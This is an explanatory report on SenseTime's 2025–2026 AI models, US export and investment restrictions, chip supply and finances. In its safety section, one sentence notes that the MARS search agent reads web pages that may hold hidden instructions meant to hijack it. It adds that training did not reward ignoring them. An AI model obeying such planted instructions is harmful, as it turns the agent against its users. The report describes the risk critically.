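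U1.6, released with open weights on 24 November, can correct text errors in its own pictures. According to 第一财经's *商汤发布并开源SenseNova U1.6* (2026), the model generates a draft, checks it against the original prompt, and generates a new version based on the text errors it found. If the night-market poster came out with "Nihgt Market" at the top, the model could detect the misspelling and redraw the poster. 钛媒体's *商汤发布并开源SenseNova U1.6，Lite版已接入多款产品* lists blurred or garbled characters, English misspellings and wrong numbering as the errors the model can correct, but not factual errors or badly drawn hands.

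With self-correction on, U1.6's score on UltraTextBench, a test of dense infographics, rose from 86.04 to 92.28. If 100 is the maximum, that is about 45% of the possible improvement. Self-correction requires a second picture, so a fairer comparison would be with the better of two posters generated without it. SenseTime also reported a gain of about 10% in aesthetic quality over U1.5 Lite in an internal evaluation.

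### Detection, segmentation and depth from one model

SenseNova-Vision, released in July 2026, returns to the work on which SenseTime built its name. Computer vision has traditionally used a different model, or at least a different output layer, for each task. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation*, instead trained one model to answer every task with text, a picture or both:

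| Task | Output for a street photograph |
|---|---|
| Detection (where the objects are) | text: "car", with the coordinates of a box around it |
| Segmentation (which pixels belong to what) | a text legend assigning colours to road, cars and sky, then a picture in those colours |
| Depth (how far away each point is) | a greyscale picture in which brightness encodes inverse distance |

Ordinary software then converts the coordinates, colours and grey levels back into measurements. Users can also combine tasks because the instructions are in plain language. For example, the model can take a point's coordinates as text and colour in the object at that point, although its segmentation training contained no such prompts.

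SenseTime made SenseNova-Vision by fine-tuning ByteDance's Bagel, which has an encoder and a VAE. Despite its name, the model does not use NEO-unify, so its results provide little evidence about encoder-free models.

SenseNova-Vision scored 66.8 on Dense200, a test of detection in crowded scenes, against 58.7 for the best competitor. Its average depth error on indoor photographs was 4.0%, close to the 3.5% of MoGe-2, a specialist model. But SenseTime had used MoGe-2 to generate part of the training data, so SenseNova-Vision was partly imitating it. SenseNova-Vision did worse at panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects, scoring 48.8 against 55.9 for the best specialist. The training also reduced some general ability, as SenseNova-Vision scored 79.0 on MMVP, a test of visual understanding, compared with 83.3 for Bagel.

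### Loop-9B

SenseTime published Loop-9B on 17 November. It takes in text and images, produces text, and runs some of its layers twice. According to TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026), it has 32 layers but performs 56 layers' worth of computation. The difference of 24 means that a token passes through 24 middle layers twice and the other eight once.

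This reduces the memory needed for the weights. An ordinary model with 56 layers of the same size would need 1.75 times as many layer parameters, or nearly 16 billion instead of nine billion. Compressed to four bits each, Loop-9B's weights take up 4.9 GB, while the ordinary model's would need at most about 8.6 GB.

It doesn't save computing time, because each token still passes through 56 layers. That takes about as long as in an ordinary 56-layer model and roughly 75% longer than a single pass through 32 layers.

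Reusing layers doesn't necessarily save working memory either. A language model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache. A layer receives different inputs on its second pass, so it normally needs a second set of stored results. With a context of 256,000 tokens, Loop-9B needs about 15 GiB in total, less than a third of it for the weights.

SenseTime says that Loop-9B is competitive with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on selected tests of agents and data analysis. If so, it does this with a third of the parameters but nearly 60% of the computation. That suits someone who has a single graphics card and doesn't mind waiting. It is less attractive to a company that serves many customers and whose main cost is computing time.

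### SenseNova-MARS, an agent that searches

An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools. SenseNova-MARS has three tools: a text search, a search for similar images, and a tool that crops a picture to enlarge a detail. If a user uploads a photograph of a racing driver and asks when the company behind a tiny logo on the sleeve was founded, the model can crop the sleeve, search for the logo, search for the company's history and then answer. In training, it could take at most ten such steps.

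In *SenseNova-MARS*, Chng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the agent on Alibaba's Qwen vision models and trained it with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned one point and the correct format half a point, with GPT-4o as the judge. They extended GSPO, a training method that takes the scores from several attempts at the same question, subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Their version, BN-GSPO, then standardises the results again across all questions in the batch.

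In an ablation on the 7B model, BN-GSPO scored 79.05 on V\*, a test of finding small details, against 53.93 for GSPO. The gap looks too large to come from the new method alone. The base model scores 75.3 on V\* without tools or extra training, so the GSPO run had probably gone wrong. On MMSearch, a search test, BN-GSPO scored 56.72 against 53.80 for GSPO, a more believable gain.

The researchers also wrote a test of their own, HR-MMSearch. It has 305 images in 4K, all from events in 2025 so that models could not simply remember the answers. Each question concerns something that fills less than 5% of the picture. GPT-4o again judged the answers, and all the models below had the same three tools:

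| Model | HR-MMSearch | MMSearch | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-32B | 54.43 | 74.27 | 69.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.52 | 74.27 | 69.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.20 | 66.08 | 67.64 |
| MARS-8B | 41.64 | 67.84 | 64.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (base of MARS-32B) | 34.43 | 49.12 | 53.82 |

The lead over Gemini 3 Pro on HR-MMSearch is 18 questions. The abstract also claims that MARS-32B surpassed Gemini on MMSearch, where the two tied. MARS had an advantage because it had trained with these tools and this judge, while the American models used the tools without such training. The comparison with its own base model is more convincing, since training added exactly 20 points on HR-MMSearch and about 16 on average. A small team can evidently get a mid-sized open model to search about as well as the best commercial models of late 2025, which Google and OpenAI have since replaced.

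### SenseNova 6.8 Flash and the Raccoon assistant

MARS is a research model. SenseTime's commercial agents do office work, and customers use them mainly through the company's office assistant, Raccoon (小浣熊). SenseTime released an earlier model, SenseNova 6.7 Flash-Lite, with a demonstration in which it analysed data on the memory-chip market, researched the industry and prepared the finished documents. The company claimed that the model led others of similar size in long tasks and planning.

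SenseNova 6.8 Flash followed on 2 November 2026. It makes animated presentations, posters and websites, and can build 3D scenes by operating programs such as Blender, according to TechNode's *SenseTime launches SenseNova 6.8 Flash for office and design workflows* (2026). SenseTime sells it through Raccoon and a subscription called Token Plan.

The main new feature is long-term memory. SenseTime's *SenseNova 6.8 Flash* advertises "cross-session context" and "proactive assistance". The agent is meant to remember a project's requirements from one conversation to the next and suggest updates when something relevant changes. For instance, if a client moves a launch from March to May, the agent might point out that last week's slides still have the old date.

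The Chinese technology site QbitAI used the model to make a website, a poster and a presentation in the customer version of the Raccoon app, but tested long-term memory and proactive help on an internal development version. The test therefore shows that SenseTime had these features working, but not how well they work in the product on sale. Long-term memory is also hard to judge from a short trial, since likely failures, such as recalling an outdated requirement, would appear only after weeks of use.

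### Licences, use and safety

U1 has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, according to TestingCatalog. The smaller MARS model has the similarly permissive MIT licence, according to *SenseNova-MARS-8B* (2025), a listing by the hosting company Featherless. Others can therefore build products on these models without paying SenseTime. They could not fully reproduce U1, because part of its training data comes from SenseTime's internal V6.5 collection. SenseNova-Vision's training data is more open, as SenseTime published 50 million examples and instructions for reconstructing the rest.

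The models show some signs of use outside SenseTime. A volunteer made compressed versions of U1 for computers with less memory, and U1.6 is available in ComfyUI, a popular program for building image-generation workflows. LibreYOLO, an object-detection project, distributes SenseNova-Vision and had to work around an error in the model's token numbering, which suggests that someone on the project ran it.

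SenseTime has written much less about safety than about performance. The main text of *SenseNova-U1* describes no dedicated safety testing. The team filtered its training data for safety and ran Claw-Eval, an agent test that combines safety, task completion and robustness in a single score. U1 8B scored 58.9 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.4, but a combined score can't show how often either model did something harmful. Diao and colleagues wrote in their ethics statement that NEO raised no safety concerns beyond those of existing models, but acknowledged that they could not rule out bias and misuse.

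That was a reasonable position for NEO, which only answers questions about pictures. U1 also generates and edits photographs of people, and SenseTime advertises U1.5 Lite as better at preserving a person's identity during editing. This is as useful for faking a photograph of a real person as it is for a portrait studio. A company that offers U1 to the public in mainland China has to follow the rules that applied to SenseChat, and can block such requests on its servers. That blocking doesn't affect someone who runs the downloaded weights at home, and SenseTime cannot recall the copies.

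MARS, the search agent, reads web pages written by strangers, some of which contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. Its training rewarded only correct answers in the correct format, so it did not directly reward ignoring those instructions.

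## US restrictions and their effect on chips and capital

Three US government departments have put SenseTime on three lists, each with different consequences. Each list names a particular legal entity, and much of the argument over the restrictions is about which entity is named. The parent company, SenseTime Group Inc., is a Cayman Islands company whose shares trade in Hong Kong. It owns or controls the other entities, including SenseTime Group Limited, Beijing SenseTime and Shenzhen SenseTime.

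| | Entity List | NS-CMIC List | Section 1260H list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Commerce | Treasury | Defense |
| Date | 9 October 2019 | 10 December 2021 | January 2025 |
| Name listed | "Sense Time"; from June 2020, Beijing SenseTime | SenseTime Group Limited | SenseTime Group |
| Stated reason | enabling repression in Xinjiang | owning a surveillance technology company | being a "Chinese military company" |
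| What it restricts | supplying the company with items under US export rules | Americans' trading in its public securities | its business with the Pentagon |
| What it leaves open | buying from the company or investing in it | trade in goods and services | most private business |

### The Entity List

In October 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, added twenty Chinese police and related bodies and eight companies, including SenseTime, to its Entity List. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (BIS, 2019) gives one reason for all 28, their part in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. BIS found that the companies were "enabling" this, but did not describe what SenseTime had supplied or to whom. Fortune (2021) attributed to BIS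 a more specific finding about DeepID, SenseTime's face-recognition technology, but that finding is not among the reasons in the notice.

A supplier needs a licence to send SenseTime anything subject to US export rules. Those rules cover American goods, software and technology, as well as foreign products with more than a small share of controlled American content and some foreign products made with American technology. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that it will refuse a licence, except for a few categories, such as items that protect against chemical and biological agents, which it judges case by case.

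### One subsidiary or the whole group?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security revised SenseTime's Entity List entry on 5 June 2020. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) changed the listed name to Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd., and made "Sense Time" one of its two aliases.

SenseTime's American lawyers, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, concluded that the restrictions applied only to the Beijing subsidiary. They relied on BIS guidance that a listing does not automatically extend to a company's parent, subsidiaries or sister companies. On this reading, an American manufacturer could sell a server to SenseTime's Shanghai company without an Entity List licence, as long as the Beijing subsidiary took no part in the purchase and did not end up with the server.

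Bloomberg News' *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* called the lawyers' interpretation narrow and said the revision appeared to add company units, not remove them. The entry itself supports the lawyers' interpretation, since an alias is just another name for the listed company and the only address is in Beijing. Still, an exporter with an order from any company called SenseTime would find that name on the list and might well refuse the sale. The Commerce Department neither accepted nor rejected the lawyers' interpretation when Axios asked about it for *Scoop* (2021).

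Axios found that Beijing SenseTime owned 68 of the 100 patents SenseTime considered material to its business. The copyright notice on SenseTime's website named the Beijing company in July 2021 and the Shanghai company by 20 August, the day SenseTime filed for its share offering. SenseTime also set up separate data storage for its phone, car and chip businesses and barred Beijing employees from projects that used restricted items.

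SenseTime said the listing did little damage to its supplies. It reported that deliveries of some items for its phone and car businesses stopped and later resumed, but that these items made up less than 0.3% of its hardware and software purchasing. It said it also lost access to certain network switches, desktop computers and design programs, which had made up less than 3%, and found substitutes at similar cost. SenseTime was trying to sell shares when it gave these figures, so it had a reason to play down the damage, although it could also have been held legally liable if it misled investors.

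In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions on listed companies to any company in which a listed company owns at least 50%. The US suspended the rule for one year that November as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so the rule applies again as of December 2026 unless the US has extended it.

Even if the 50% rule were in force, it would not cover the whole SenseTime group, because it extends restrictions only from an owner to its subsidiaries. It would reach companies that Beijing SenseTime owns, but not the Cayman parent or a sister company in Shanghai. To restrict the whole group, BIS would have to list the parent and, if the rule were still suspended, the other subsidiaries too.

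### The Treasury's list and the share offering

On 10 December 2021, days before SenseTime expected to list in Hong Kong, the US Treasury issued an order that prohibits Americans from buying or selling the publicly traded securities of SenseTime Group Limited, or securities designed to give exposure to them. The ban took effect on 8 February 2022, and existing holders had a year from 10 December to sell.

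SenseTime's *Supplemental Prospectus* (2021) argued that the Treasury had put only SenseTime Group Limited on its list, a wholly owned subsidiary with no publicly traded securities for Americans to stop trading. The shares on offer were in the parent company, which was not on the list. Treasury guidance supported this distinction because the list, unlike many US sanctions, does not automatically cover companies connected to a listed one by ownership.

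The lawyers therefore concluded that Americans could legally buy the new shares and that existing American shareholders could keep theirs. SenseTime still excluded all US investors from the offering because of the "dynamic and evolving nature" of US regulations, since the Treasury could add the parent company to its list at any time.

SenseTime postponed the offering on 13 December and relaunched it a week later with the same 1.5 billion shares and price range of HK$3.85 to HK$3.99. *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors* (Wei, 2021) lists five cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before an offering opens, that left before the relaunch. Four were overseas funds and one was Chinese. Five investors from mainland China and Hong Kong replaced them, and total commitments rose from $450 million to $512 million.

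More than four fifths of that money came from three state-backed investors. A national fund for reforming state-owned enterprises committed $200 million, an investment company owned by Shanghai's Xuhui district committed $150 million, and a subsidiary of a Shanghai state-owned group committed $72.5 million. At the final price, these three would take about 57% of the shares on offer.

SenseTime sold the shares at HK$3.85 and raised about HK$5.78 billion, or $743 million, according to Caixin's *China’s Biggest AI Startup Aims to Raise $742 Million in Hong Kong* (2021). It would have raised HK$210 million more at the top of the price range. Earlier that year, people familiar with the plans had told Bloomberg News that the offering could raise at least $2 billion. The Treasury's action can't explain most of that fall, because SenseTime had set the smaller size before 10 December. SenseTime still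 raised the money, but the Treasury's action delayed the offering by about two weeks and made it more dependent on the Chinese state.

### The findings on Uyghur recognition

The U.S. Treasury gave a more specific reason than BIS had. According to its *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, Shenzhen SenseTime developed face-recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". The subsidiary's patent applications had highlighted its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

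In its *Company Statement* (2021), SenseTime called the accusations "unfounded" and said they reflected a "fundamental misperception" of its business. It wrote that it had complied with applicable laws in all material respects and that an ethics council with outside members oversaw its work. In 2019, after the New York Times reported that Chinese authorities used its software to monitor Uyghurs, SenseTime told the newspaper that it knew of no such use.

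SenseTime also told investors that sales to customers in Xinjiang made up 0.09% of its revenue in 2018, 0.6% in 2019 and 0.002% in 2020, and that it had none in the first half of 2021. Based on the yearly revenue in SenseTime's *Annual Report 2022*, those sales were about 18 million yuan in 2019 and about 70,000 yuan in 2020.

If these figures are right, Xinjiang was never an important market for SenseTime. But they don't refute the Treasury's finding, which concerns what a subsidiary developed, not where the group earned its money. Police elsewhere in China could use the same software to pick out Uyghurs, and their payments would not count as Xinjiang sales. Depending on how SenseTime counted, software that reached Xinjiang through a contractor in another province would not count either. And 18 million yuan could buy a lot of face-recognition software. However, a patent application shows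 that a company claimed a capability, not that any customer used it, and the Treasury's announcement describes no particular sale by SenseTime to the Xinjiang police.

### The Pentagon's list and the investment rules

In January 2025 the Defense Department added SenseTime to its Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies", and kept it there in June 2026. The legal definition is broad and can include a company that contributes to military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The Pentagon publishes the names without giving a detailed reason for each. SenseTime had told investors in 2021 that its products were for civilian and commercial use, not military use. The company said its addition to the list had "no factual basis" and would have "no material impact" on its global operations, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech companies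 Tencent, CATL and others protest US listings*.

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) described the list as mainly a way to "name and shame", with secondary effects on Pentagon suppliers, Pentagon-funded research and the hiring of lobbying firms. A separate law bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies from 30 June 2026, and from buying their products through third parties a year later. SenseTime probably had little Pentagon business to lose. The greater risk is that banks and customers become wary, or that Congress attaches further penalties to the list, which Crowell & Moring considered likely.

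US rules on outbound investment cover SenseTime because of what it develops, though they don't name it. Since January 2025, the Treasury has prohibited Americans from making certain private investments in Chinese developers of AI for military use or mass surveillance, or of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Americans must notify the Treasury of such investments if the models were trained with more than 10²³ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 10²⁴ for InternLM, a 2023 language model that SenseTime co-developed. Such investments in a developer of models that size would require notification.

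The 2025 US investment rules generally exempt publicly traded securities, so they matter more for private investments in SenseTime's subsidiaries than for its Hong Kong shares. In December 2025 Congress wrote these restrictions into statute and gave the Treasury until early 2027 to write new regulations. The 2025 rules apply until the new ones take effect.

### Can Americans download the models?

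None of these measures prohibits an ordinary American from downloading SenseTime's open weights. The Entity List restricts what people send to the company, not what they receive from it. The Treasury's list covers securities, and downloading a model is not an investment. The department's guidance explicitly excludes purchases of goods and services from the restrictions, so an American could also pay for SenseTime's API. The Pentagon's list applies to the Pentagon and those who do business with it.

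Pentagon suppliers and Americans who want to work with SenseTime's engineers should be more careful. A supplier's product built on SenseNova U1 might raise questions under the procurement ban. Sending unpublished, controlled technology to Beijing SenseTime could require a licence, even though using the published model does not.

### SenseCore and the supply of chips

SenseTime has kept expanding SenseCore, its computing infrastructure, despite the restrictions. In early 2023 the company reported that SenseCore had 27,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and a capacity of 5,000 petaflops, where one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) gives 12,000 petaflops, and its August *Interim Results Announcement* (2026) gives 48,000, which is 9.6 times the early 2023 figure.

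The real growth may be smaller, because a chip's speed depends on the precision of its arithmetic and SenseTime did not state the precision. The 2023 figures average about 185 trillion operations a second per GPU. Nvidia's A100, a common training chip at the time, has a peak of 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers but only 19.5 trillion with ordinary 32-bit numbers, so SenseTime was probably counting 16-bit operations. Many newer chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. If SenseTime used 8-bit speeds for the 2026 total, the like-for-like increase would be roughly 4.8 times.

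The 2026 total also covers all the computing power SenseTime operates, not just what it uses for SenseNova. SenseCore serves four outside developers of foundation models as well as other customers.

Some of the new capacity uses Chinese chips. SenseTime reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their hardware to U1 by the day of its release. It has built a cluster of Chinese chips in Saudi Arabia and plans a centre in Hong Kong with 40,000 petaflops by 2030. It also says its engineers raised "model floating-point utilization", the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work on the model, to as much as 2.5 times the manufacturer's baseline on mainstream Chinese chips. The claim is hard to judge without the baseline figure, since a large relative gain is easier when the original software is poor.

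SenseTime has not disclosed what share of the 48,000 petaflops comes from Chinese chips, but its wording suggests that it still relies on foreign ones for the hardest work. It distinguishes "domestic" from "advanced" compute, and "advanced" presumably means Nvidia's processors. The company uses advanced compute to train its agents on long contexts. In reinforcement learning, it uses both kinds to generate the model's attempts at each task, because this work is easier to spread across different machines.

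This shift owes more to pressures on all Chinese companies than to SenseTime's place on the Entity List. Since October 2022, the US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to all of China, including to companies not on the list, and it has revised the limits several times. The Chinese government also encourages Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. If the American server in the earlier example contained a restricted chip, the seller would need a licence whichever SenseTime company ordered it.

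The best evidence of the Entity List's own effect comes from 2019 to 2022, when SenseTime was listed but the broader controls did not yet exist. In those years SenseTime reported only minor disruption and built up most of the computing power it had in early 2023. Both the listing and the broader controls have applied since then. Suppliers may treat SenseTime more cautiously than an unlisted rival, but SenseTime has published nothing that would let an outsider measure the difference.

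### Revenue, losses and new capital

Changes in SenseTime's revenue do not match the dates of the listings. Revenue grew by 14% in 2020 and 36% in 2021, the two years after the Entity List decision. It then fell in 2022, which SenseTime blamed on the pandemic, and again in 2023. According to SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025*, revenue rose by 33% to 5.01 billion yuan in 2025, the year the Pentagon added the company to its list. Revenue might have grown faster without the restrictions, but they did not prevent a recovery.

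The first half of 2026 brought SenseTime's first net profit since it went public:

| Million yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,358 | 2,911 |
| Generative AI revenue | 1,816 | 2,327 |
| Gross profit minus selling, administrative and research costs | −2,080 | −1,338 |
| Adjusted net result | −1,182 | −386 |
| Net result | −1,489 | 617 |

Generative AI made up 79.9% of SenseTime's revenue in the first half of 2026. This category includes cloud services as well as the company's own models and agents, so the figure does not measure SenseNova's sales.

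The profit of 617 million yuan depended on investment gains. SenseTime recorded a net gain of 1,249 million from increases in the value of investments it had not yet sold, and another 521 million from disposing of subsidiaries. Its adjusted loss of 386 million excludes the first gain, along with share-based pay and a smaller item, but still includes the 521 million, which makes the underlying business look better than it was. The third row of the table excludes both gains and shows that SenseTime was still losing money on its operations, although the loss had shrunk by 36%. Most of the improvement came from lower costs, chiefly a 17% cut in research and development spending, and the rest from higher gross profit.

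SenseTime therefore still needs outside capital, and it has been able to raise it. It sold 1.75 billion new shares at HK$1.80 in December 2025 and another 1.7 billion at HK$1.91 in April 2026. The two sales raised about HK$6.4 billion after costs, more than the 2021 offering. SenseTime set aside 40% of the April money for SenseCore, with a focus on Chinese chips. But the new shares sold for about half the 2021 price, so the company had to issue more than twice as many. American restrictions may have lowered the price by keeping some buyers away, though losses of 18.7 billion yuan from 2022 to 2025 would have depressed it anyway.
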